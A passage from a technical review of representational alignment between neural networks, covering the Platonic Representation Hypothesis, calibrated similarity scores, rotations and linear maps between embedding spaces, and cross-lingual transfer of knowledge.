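This correction matters most for a claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola. The paper proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when they are trained with different objectives and on different data or modalities (kinds of data, such as text and images). The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this hypothesis, images and text are like shadows of the same world, and more capable models come closer to representing the world itself.

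*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that it is unclear what the models are supposed to converge on. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, but a distribution is not a representation. We can still test the hypothesis's prediction that representations become more similar as models improve.

Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then counted how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours the two kinds of model shared. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models.

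Gröger and colleagues repeated this with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). There were up to eight times as many dimensions as items, so the chance level of CKA could be very high. They calculated how strongly each score, before and after calibration, correlated with the language models' ability.

| Score | Correlation with ability before | Correlation with ability after |
|---|---|---|
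| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (on fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Better language models no longer had clearly higher scores on the measures that use all distances or dot products, such as CKA, but they still did on the neighbour score. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, so the trend it had still shown probably came from the search over layers. All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of score.

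Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the models agree on how far apart close neighbours are, using a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items within a chosen range. At the shortest range, the raw scores were near 1, but the calibrated scores were about 0, and for most pairs of models the score did not differ significantly from chance. This is weak evidence that the models disagree, because at such a short range almost every item is similar only to itself, which leaves few pairs of different items to compare.

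They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the exact distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since two models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

### From a thousand items to millions

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues, including Alexei Efros, a critic of the hypothesis, argue that 1,024 items are too few to test agreement on close neighbours. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have no close match, so both models could pick the only other vehicle as its nearest neighbour. In a larger collection, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so the models would disagree even though both choices are sensible.

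To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, using the vision model DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter language model OpenLLaMA.

| Items to choose from | Shared neighbours, k = 1 | Shared neighbours, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The agreement fell almost to zero, but the level expected by chance fell faster. With k = 10, the score went from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. The models therefore still agree far more than chance would predict, but their neighbours differ more than 99% of the time.

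These scores measure different things, even though k is the same. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million. When the researchers kept k at 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Among a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did again when k was 1% of the collection.

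In a large collection, tiny differences between crowded items can change their order, but the controls mostly rule this out as the reason the neighbour score drops. The 3- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour 59% to 62% of the time for every collection of up to a million items. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed 35% to 45% of the time. Poor captions were not the main cause either, since replacing them with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores, but they still fell as the collection grew.

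The neighbour score also depends on near-duplicates. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of pictures per caption to 12, the score at k = 10 dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, because most of the vision model's neighbours were now other pictures for the same caption. RSA stayed between 0.56 and 0.59, and CKA between 0.63 and 0.66.

The original trend has also weakened with newer language models. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line relating ability to agreement with DINOv2 in the 19 models from the original study, then used it to predict the agreement of 36 newer models. The line still had some predictive value when they measured ability by next-word prediction or by a test of common sense. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, it did worse than guessing the newer models' average, because their agreement had levelled off.

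### Neighbours, distances and global structure

You et al. object to Gröger et al.'s conclusion for another reason. Unlike CKA, the neighbour score covers only close items and ignores exact distances. Either difference could explain why one trend survived and the other did not. You et al. therefore built a score that covers the whole collection but still ignores exact distances.

The score is the share of links that the two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. Each tree starts with the items unconnected. The algorithm goes through the possible links from shortest to longest and adds a link only if it joins two groups that are still separate, so the finished tree connects 1,024 items with 1,023 links. By chance, the score would be only 2/n, where n is the number of items, or about 0.002.

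On the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, the tree score was significant for every pair and generally rose with ability, like the neighbour score. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends to global structure. However, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The two scores therefore measure much the same thing, and their high correlation is only modest evidence about global structure.

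You and colleagues then applied their distance weighting, described earlier, to both shared neighbours and shared links. A smaller τ (not the τ used for calibration) makes the test stricter. A 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39 when τ = 0.1, while a 1% difference reduces it to 0.37 when τ = 0.01.

| Strictness τ | Share of neighbour score kept | Share of tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
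| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The decline itself is weak evidence, because any two models that are not identical would lose most of their score at the strictest settings. Comparing two language models or two vision models would show how much of the loss is specific to this pairing. For both scores, the trend with ability also flattened as the test became stricter, which is better evidence. The same happened when You and colleagues compared 143 pairs of video and language models.

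All three studies find that vision and language models agree well above chance on which items roughly belong together, but agree less on finer details. Gröger and colleagues call this shared structure local, and You and colleagues call it relational. Both used about 1,000 items and k = 10 nearest neighbours, so their results can't answer Koepke and colleagues' objection that such neighbourhoods are coarse.

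The evidence conflicts on whether global scores lose their trend. Koepke and colleagues calibrated RSA in the same way and found that it still followed ability among the original 19 language models. Ability, measured by tests of next-word prediction or common sense, explained 60% to 69% of the variation in RSA, depending on the test, compared with 21% to 32% for CKA. RSA covers all pairs of items, so global scale alone can't explain why CKA lost the trend. Their version of RSA uses only the order of the distances, which fits You and colleagues' view that exact distances are the weak point. But on all six tests, calibrated RSA failed to predict the newer models, so this trend may not continue either.

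### What carries over to two language models

Most of this evidence compares a vision model with a language model, so it is a poor guide to how closely two language models agree. Two models that process the same text have much more in common. On the Wikipedia items with long captions, Koepke and colleagues found RSA scores of 0.92 to 0.99 between language models and at most 0.64 between a vision model and a language model. With the original short captions, two language models from different families scored lower, at 0.75.

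In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla gave sentences to 16 language models, from BERT-like models to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and compared the hidden states in the second-to-last layer. The RSA score was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 when they included only pairs that were among the closest 0.5% in at least one of the two models being compared.

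This gap probably exaggerates the disagreement about close neighbours. A selected pair that is not close in the first model must be close in the second, which lowers the correlation even for unrelated models. Wu and Khosla also used gradual weights, which don't have this problem, and found the same pattern. But any correlation tends to fall when it covers only a narrow range of distances, because small random differences then matter more. When Wu and Khosla instead grouped sentences by meaning, RSA was 0.50 within sets of related sentences, about the same as the 0.48 between sentences from different sets.

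Their scores are also much lower than those of Koepke and colleagues, who used long picture captions and searched for the best pair of layers. These choices and the wider range of models may each explain part of the difference. Neither study measured whether two language models become more alike as both improve.

Wu and Khosla's other tests show why a significant score doesn't necessarily reflect meaning. Lists of made-up words still gave an RSA score of 0.31, compared with about 0.48 for sentences with only one word replaced by a made-up one. The models' agreement on these lists may come from length or spelling. Shuffling breaks up that agreement too, so a permutation test can't distinguish it from agreement based on meaning.

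The chance levels apply to any two models. The same kind of rescaling, with the average shuffled score as the threshold, lowers Zhou and colleagues' CKA for translations only from 0.78 to 0.73 for sentences and from 0.36 to 0.34 for single words. Lee and colleagues compared 20,000 tokens, so the standard deviation of RSA over shuffles could be as high as 1/√19,999 = 0.007. The correlation of 0.01 they found between the embeddings of the 1B and 8B Llama models may therefore be due to chance, but the other scores in that comparison are far above chance.

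Comparing token embeddings requires no search over layers, so depth is not a problem, but the number of words still affects the scores, especially neighbour scores. In a list of 1,000 common words, the nearest neighbour of "snake" might be "fish", and it could easily be the same in two models. In a full vocabulary, "snakes", "Snake", "serpent" and "python" would all be close candidates, so a match would be less likely. If one pair of models scores 0.5 on the short list and another scores 0.3 on the full vocabulary, the second pair is not necessarily less alike. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* prefers the Information Imbalance partly because the neighbour score depends on sample size in this way. Researchers who use the neighbour score should compare only results with the same word list and the same k, and repeat the comparison with several values of k.

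## Fitting a map from one model's space to the other's

With a fitted map, we can take a vector from one model and find its counterpart in the other, which we can't do with RSA, CKA or the neighbour score because they only measure how well two patterns of similarity agree. To fit the map, we take words that both models have and find the transformation that best carries the first model's vectors onto the second's. We then compare each mapped vector with the second model's vector for the same word.

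### The best rotation

Procrustes alignment allows only rotations. Let x₁, ..., xₙ be the first model's word vectors and y₁, ..., yₙ the second's, with zeros added to the shorter vectors if the widths differ. We want the orthogonal matrix R that minimises the total squared distance

Σ|Rxᵢ − yᵢ|² = Σ|xᵢ|² + Σ|yᵢ|² − 2Σ yᵢ · Rxᵢ

The first two sums don't depend on R, so the task is to make the last sum as large as possible. Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966:

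1. Add up the products yᵢxᵢᵀ to get a matrix M with d rows and d columns.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal, with entries s₁, ..., s_d that are never negative.
3. The best rotation is R = UVᵀ.

To see why this works, let W = VᵀRᵀU. The sum we want to maximise then equals s₁w₁₁ + ... + s_d w_dd. W is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when W is the identity matrix, which happens when R = UVᵀ.

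For the four-word models A and B, M has the rows (0, −2) and (2, 0). Both singular values are 2, so R is M divided by 2, which is the quarter turn that relates the two models. R takes model A's vector for "dog", (0.8, 0.6), to (−0.6, 0.8), which is model B's vector for "dog".

### Testing on held-out words

A close fit on the words used to fit a map is weak evidence that two models have similar embeddings. Suppose two models of width 1,024 each assign random directions to 40 words. Each model's 40 vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a rotation can map one set almost exactly onto the other, however we pair the words. After the best rotation, the average cosine between paired vectors is about 0.99. For a forty-first word, not used in the fitting, the cosine is about 0 because the two models' vectors are unrelated.

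Fitting to more words reduces the problem. When the number of words n is much larger than the width d, the best rotation between two unrelated sets of random vectors gives an average cosine of about 0.85√(d/n). This is 0.17 for 50,000 words at a width of 2,048, roughly the size of the OLMo models that Lopardo and colleagues compared. Their cosines after rotation, 0.42 and 0.67, are well above that.

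It is safer to fit the map on, say, 80% of the words and calculate the cosines for the rest. These held-out cosines also need to be compared with a chance level, which can be estimated by shuffling the held-out pairs. If all the vectors in each model share a large common component, a rotation that lines up the two common components gives every word a high cosine, even when it is paired with the wrong word, so the cosines stay high after shuffling. Centering both models' vectors before fitting mostly prevents this.

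### How close a fit the similarities guarantee

If two models have exactly the same dot products, some rotation lines them up perfectly. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, proved what follows when the dot products only nearly agree. Let δ² be the average squared difference between the two models' dot products, over all pairs of words. Then the best rotation satisfies

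average |Rxᵢ − yᵢ|² ≤ √(2d) δ

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos, so the average cosine after rotation is at least 1 − √(2d) δ/2. At a width of 1,024, this bound is 0.77 when δ is 0.01, but it falls to about 0 when δ is 0.044, which is the value we would expect from two unrelated models. The dot products of random vectors have a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √(2/d), or 0.044.

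This lets us work out what an RSA score implies about a rotation. Suppose the cosines in both models have the same average and a standard deviation of 0.1. An RSA score of r then corresponds to δ = 0.1 × √(2(1 − r)). At a width of 1,024, a score of 0.99 guarantees an average cosine of at least 0.68 after rotation, but a score of 0.9 is too low to guarantee any alignment. We therefore still need to fit the map and test it, even when the two models' similarities agree closely.

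The bound describes the worst case, and Maystre and colleagues constructed an example that reaches it. They also compared seven text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. For all 21 pairs of models, the distance after rotation was well below the bound.

### Allowing the map to stretch

A free linear map can be any matrix A. The one that minimises the total squared distance is

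A = M(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹

provided that the x's span the whole space. This map can undo a stretch, which a rotation can't. Take model A and the version of it in which every word's second coordinate is doubled. The best rotation between them is no rotation at all, and "dog" still has a cosine of only 0.94 with its stretched counterpart. A free map halves the second coordinate and matches all four words exactly.

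A free map overfits more easily than a rotation because it has more adjustable numbers. At a width of 1,024, it has 1,048,576 and a rotation has 523,776. If there are at most 1,024 words and their vectors are linearly independent, a free map can fit any pairing perfectly, including a random one. Many researchers therefore penalize large entries in A, a method called ridge regression.

Maystre and colleagues tested whether a free map works better than a rotation in practice. They used one embedding model for search queries and another for the documents, and fitted each map on 10,000 documents. Without a map, search across models failed almost completely. Search worked with a rotation, and in two of three tasks, a stronger query model could substantially improve the results even with document vectors from a weaker model. A free map always fits the sample at least as closely as a rotation, but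 the rotation consistently gave better search results when the query model was stronger. Maystre and colleagues suggest that a rotation preserves useful distinctions in the stronger model's geometry, while a free map loses some of them. When the query model was weaker, the free map sometimes did better.

A free map can also change which items are neighbours, so a good fit does not show that two models had the same neighbours to begin with. Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, measured this effect using image models and two sky surveys that had photographed the same objects. They fitted a ridge map from one survey's vectors to the other's on 13,107 objects and tested it on 3,277 others. The average share of common neighbours (k = 10) rose from 0.022 to 0.042 after mapping, compared with a chance level of 0.003. A rotation cannot change this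 score, but the fitted maps stretched some directions far more than others. The gain was also larger for larger models. In this setting, larger models were easier to map onto each other, but their original neighbourhoods were only slightly more alike than those of smaller models.

### Translating between languages

Linear maps between word spaces come from research on translation. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used a bilingual dictionary to fit unconstrained linear maps between the word vectors of different languages, such as English and Spanish, then used the maps to translate words outside the dictionary. Such dictionaries typically have a few thousand entries, according to *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018). Later work restricted the map to a rotation to preserve each language's geometry. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and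 colleagues aligned the spaces without a dictionary. Their method worked for distant pairs such as English and Chinese, and for some pairs it did better than methods with a dictionary. But in 2018, Anders Søgaard and colleagues showed that this kind of alignment fails when the two spaces differ too much in shape, as they do for English and Finnish. The method was part of the problem, since *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes a different method that aligns English and Finnish.

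Even a good map can produce wrong translations because of hubness. In high-dimensional spaces, some words are moderately close to many others, so they are often the nearest neighbour of words they don't translate. Conneau and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering the similarity scores of words in crowded parts of the space.

### Shared words as coordinates

It is also possible to compare vectors directly without fitting a map, by describing each word through its similarity to a fixed set of other words. Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name relative representations. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, gives the definition. Choose anchor words a₁, ..., a_k that both models have, and replace the vector of each word z by the list

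(cos(z, a₁), cos(z, a₂), ..., cos(z, a_k))

With "cat" and "truck" as anchors, "dog" becomes (0.8, 0) and "car" becomes (0, 0.8) in both models A and B. The first number is the similarity to "cat" in each model, so the lists can be compared entry by entry. Each list is a row of the similarity matrix, cut down to the anchor columns. Rotations therefore leave relative representations unchanged, as with RSA, but a stretch changes them.

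*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) used the whole vocabulary in a similar way, with dot products instead of cosines. Each vector becomes a list with one number per token, and models with the same tokenizer have lists of the same length and order. The paper applied this to weight vectors from BERT models that differed only in their random seed. When layers were paired across models to make these lists as similar as possible, most layers matched the layer with the same number. When the original weight vectors were compared instead, the pairing looked random, as we would expect if the models' spaces have different orientations.

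They also used the vocabulary to pass hidden states from one GPT-2 model to another. For each hidden state in the first model, they found the vector in the second model whose dot products with all the token vectors were as close as possible to the original ones. They used this method to feed hidden states from a 24-layer model into the last three layers of a 12-layer model, which they had fine-tuned to recognise positive and negative film reviews. The combined model reached about 70% accuracy in 3 of 11 runs but did no better than guessing (50%) in the other eight, so the token vectors alone don't reliably show how hidden states correspond.

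### Mapping without known pairs

All these methods require matched items. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed this requirement for text embedding models with a method called vec2vec. It uses vectors for one set of texts from the first model and vectors for entirely different texts from the second. Small networks translate each model's vectors into a common space and from there into the other model's space. During training, these networks have to meet several conditions:

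1. Another network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail to do so.
2. Translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original.
3. The dot products between vectors should stay the same after translation.

The third condition uses similarity structure directly, and it allows the method to work without pairs. If two models place texts in the same pattern, there is only one way to lay one pattern over the other, unless the pattern is symmetrical. The four-word models A and B, for example, match just as well in reverse order, so no method that uses only the similarities can identify the right order.

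Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages per model and tested translation in all 20 directions between five models. For each translated vector, they checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the target space belonged to the right text. It did for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the models. But in 6 of the 20 directions, the untranslated vectors already had an accuracy of 99% or more. These six involve only GTE, Stella and E5, which are all built on BERT. The three models probably started from the same BERT weights and kept much of the same orientation. The other 14 directions are better evidence that vec2vec works, because it raised accuracy from zero to at least 82%.

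Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on search questions and Wikipedia answers. It also worked well on tweets, with an accuracy of 87% or more for most directions. On medical records, accuracy was below 30% for most of those 14 directions, and only 1% for translation from a model called GTR to E5. Yet the average cosine between translated and correct vectors in that case was 0.82. Presumably most vectors in E5 have high cosines with each other, so a translated vector's cosine with the wrong text's vector is almost as high as with the right one. This is why cosines after mapping should be compared with those of mismatched pairs.

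vec2vec is also unstable. Jha and colleagues trained it from several random starts and kept the best. Dar found a simpler and steadier method, mini-vec2vec, which assumes that the map is nearly a rotation:

1. Group the texts in each space into clusters and find the centre of each cluster.
2. Calculate the cosines between the centres within each model, then pair up the two models' centres so that their similarity matrices agree as closely as possible.
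3. Describe each text by its cosines with the paired centres, and match each text in the first space with the average of the most similar texts in the second.
4. Fit a rotation to these matches, use it to find better matches, and repeat.

The second step searches for the pairing that gives the highest agreement between the two similarity matrices, whereas RSA measures the agreement for a known pairing. Clustering gives different results each time, so Dar runs the first two steps repeatedly and combines the results.

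Dar repeated the main vec2vec experiment with the same embedding models, and mini-vec2vec did as well as vec2vec or better. It used 60,000 vectors instead of 2 million and ran on an ordinary processor. Because its map is almost a pure rotation, its success is good evidence that these models' spaces differ mainly in orientation, at least on the kind of text used for fitting. The results also matter for security, because someone who steals a database of vectors from an unknown model could translate them into a known model's space and recover some of what the texts were about.

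### Moving steering vectors between models

Lee and colleagues used least squares to fit an unconstrained linear map, A, to 100,000 unembeddings so that they could transfer steering vectors between models. They then steered the target model by adding αAv to its hidden states at one layer, where v is the steering vector from the other model and α sets the strength.

A map fitted on output vectors also works in the middle of a model. One reason is that each block only adds to the residual stream, so a vector added at an earlier layer can persist to the end, where adding a token's unembedding to the hidden state raises that token's score. The unembeddings nearest to a steering vector also often belong to related tokens. One of the vectors that Lee and colleagues moved makes a model more short-sighted, so that it chooses a million dollars today over a billion next year. After the vector was moved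 from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to the 3-billion one, the tokens nearest to it included "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate".

Lee and colleagues tested the Llama 3 models on seven behaviours, using questions with two possible answers, and measured how steering changed the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. In the GPT-2 models, they subtracted a vector for toxic language while the models continued 1,199 prompts known to produce such language. Most transferred vectors worked about as well as the target model's own in GPT-2 too, but they give no overall figure for how much of the effect survives.

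*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) gives such a figure for models from different companies. It mapped concept directions from a Gemma model to a Llama model. On a measure of how faithfully steering produced the concept, directions mapped by a rotation scored an average of 5.6 points lower across layers than the Llama model's own directions. The rotation did better than an unconstrained linear map, as it mostly did in the search tests.

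In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that make a model answer in a particular language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others, and generally better for more frequent languages. Vectors for following format instructions worked even less well. A map is fitted to minimise the average error over its fitting data, so it may be least accurate for concepts that are rare in that data. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fits the map to hidden states instead of unembeddings, which at least makes the fitting data more like the vectors to be moved.

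### Three BERT models trained on different languages

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used rotations to compare three BERT models, each trained on only one language (English, Chinese or French). They gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language, about 1,650 sentences, and averaged the hidden states within each sentence. For each pair of languages, they fitted a rotation on half of the sentences and tested it on the other half.

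On the held-out sentences, the correlation between rotated and actual vectors averaged 0.115 over all layers and pairs of languages, relative to a baseline from untrained BERT models. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last. English and French were generally more alike than either was to Chinese. The models therefore share some structure, since a rotation fitted to one set of sentences also partly aligns their vectors for new ones.

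The low correlations probably understate the similarity. BERT's usual width is 768, so 825 sentences barely outnumber the dimensions, and noise strongly affects the fitted rotation. Maystre and colleagues found that search results kept improving until they used about 10,000 texts. Zhou and colleagues used CKA, which needs no fitting, and obtained much higher scores for separate models of different languages, although CKA scores and correlations after rotation are not on the same scale.

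### Two copies of English in one model

A researcher can fit a map between two spaces, but a language model has no such map unless it learns one. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without one. They gave a model two copies of its vocabulary and trained it on English text, half of it written with each copy. The two copies of "dog" are then unrelated tokens, although they occur in the same contexts.

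To track knowledge, they added invented facts to the training text, such as one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared up to 1,000 times in each copy, in varied wording. Multiple-choice questions measured how much each exposure helped. The transfer score is how much an exposure in the other copy helps, as a percentage of how much an exposure in the same copy helps.

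A model with 360 million parameters scored −2.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero, yet its two sets of embeddings had much the same geometry. The table compares this model with two others that Gaber and colleagues trained differently. One was trained on documents that mixed words from both copies, and the other started with identical vectors for matching tokens. The similarity scores are calibrated so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the cosine for held-out tokens after applying a linear map fitted on the other tokens.

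| Training | Transfer score | Raw cosine | CKA | Shared neighbours, k = 10 | Cosine after a fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | −2.6% | 0.012 | 0.682 | 0.654 | 0.560 |
| Mixed documents | 71.8% | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Same starting vectors | 78.6% | 0.939 | 0.957 | 0.854 | 0.960 |

In the first row, the two copies share about two thirds of their neighbours and a linear map brings them fairly close together, but matching tokens have almost perpendicular vectors. The copies resemble each other about as much as the embeddings of two separately trained models do. The later layers respond to particular directions, so a fact learned through one copy's directions doesn't transfer to the other's. In the other two models, the raw cosine rose far more than the geometry scores, and knowledge did transfer between the copies. A 7-billion-parameter model with separate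 copies gave nearly the same result as the small one, with a raw cosine of 0.013 and a transfer score of −1.5%.

A further experiment makes it more likely that mixed documents and shared starting vectors help because they lead to shared coordinates. Gaber and colleagues forced matching tokens to have the same values in some of their coordinates and left the rest free. Sharing 20% of the coordinates gave a transfer score of 8.6%, sharing 50% gave 82.7%, and sharing 99% gave 99.1%. Reusing the first copy's tokens in a scrambled order, so that the token for "dog" might stand for "truck" in the second copy, did not help, and the score was −2.6% again.

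The exact percentages are uncertain because each setting is a single training run and the score assumes that every exposure helps equally, although later exposures help less. With a formula that allows for this, the score for shared starting vectors falls from 78.6% to 45.1%. Separate copies score about zero with either formula, so the contrast remains clear.

Transfer was harder to achieve between real languages. A model trained on English and Arabic had a transfer score of 0.9%. Mixing the two languages within documents raised it to at most 2.2%, a difference that could easily be noise. Replacing each Arabic word with its English translation, while keeping Arabic word order, raised the score to 12.6%. With a shuffled dictionary the score was only 3.0%, so the shared tokens also need to have shared meanings. Even with the correct dictionary, most of the possible transfer was missing, perhaps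 because the grammar still differed and word-by-word translation introduced errors.

### How much mixed text is enough

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* proposes an explanation for when mixing two languages in text aligns their coordinates. In its artificial languages, each part of a sentence has an equivalent in the other language. The study swapped each part for its equivalent with probability ε, then tested whether a linear formula that recovers a shared hidden symbol in one language also worked in the other.

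The formula carried over only when the model had been trained on enough mixed sentences. The amount of training data required was inversely proportional to ε, so a tenth of the mixing required ten times the data. This is because a model can link the two languages only through examples in which they occur together, and the number of those is proportional to ε times the amount of data. When ε was 0, no amount of data was enough.

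Mixed documents worked with two copies of English, which fits this account, but their failure with Arabic doesn't obviously fit. Gaber and colleagues mixed up to 60% of documents and replaced up to half of the words in them, and more mixing did not clearly help. The quality of the mixed text may explain this. In the artificial languages and the two copies of English, every replacement is an exact equivalent. An Arabic word substituted from a dictionary may have the wrong sense or grammatical form for its sentence, so it is a weaker clue that the two words belong together. The studies also measure different things, since a model could represent a shared concept along the same directions in two languages and still fail to recall in one language a fact it learned in the other.

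### Choosing between RSA and a map

RSA is better than fitting a map for testing whether two models organise a set of words alike. It has no fitted parameters, so it can't overfit, and it works with a few dozen words, far too few to fit a map between embeddings with 1,024 dimensions.

A map is needed to answer questions about a particular vector, such as whether a steering vector will work in another model, or where a word that only one model has would lie in the other's space. Fitting a map requires many more matched words than the models have dimensions, and the map should preferably be tested on the kind of vector it will be used for. Both a rotation and an unconstrained map are worth fitting. If the unconstrained map does much better on held-out words, the models probably differ by a stretch as well as a rotation, and the stretch will have lowered their RSA score.

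Whether a model can use what it learned in one language when it works in another depends on whether the two languages share coordinates. Testing this must involve the model's vectors as they are, either by comparing them directly or by applying a formula fitted to one language to the other without refitting. A high RSA score or a good fitted map between the languages is not enough, because the model with two copies of English had similar geometry and a good map but no transfer.
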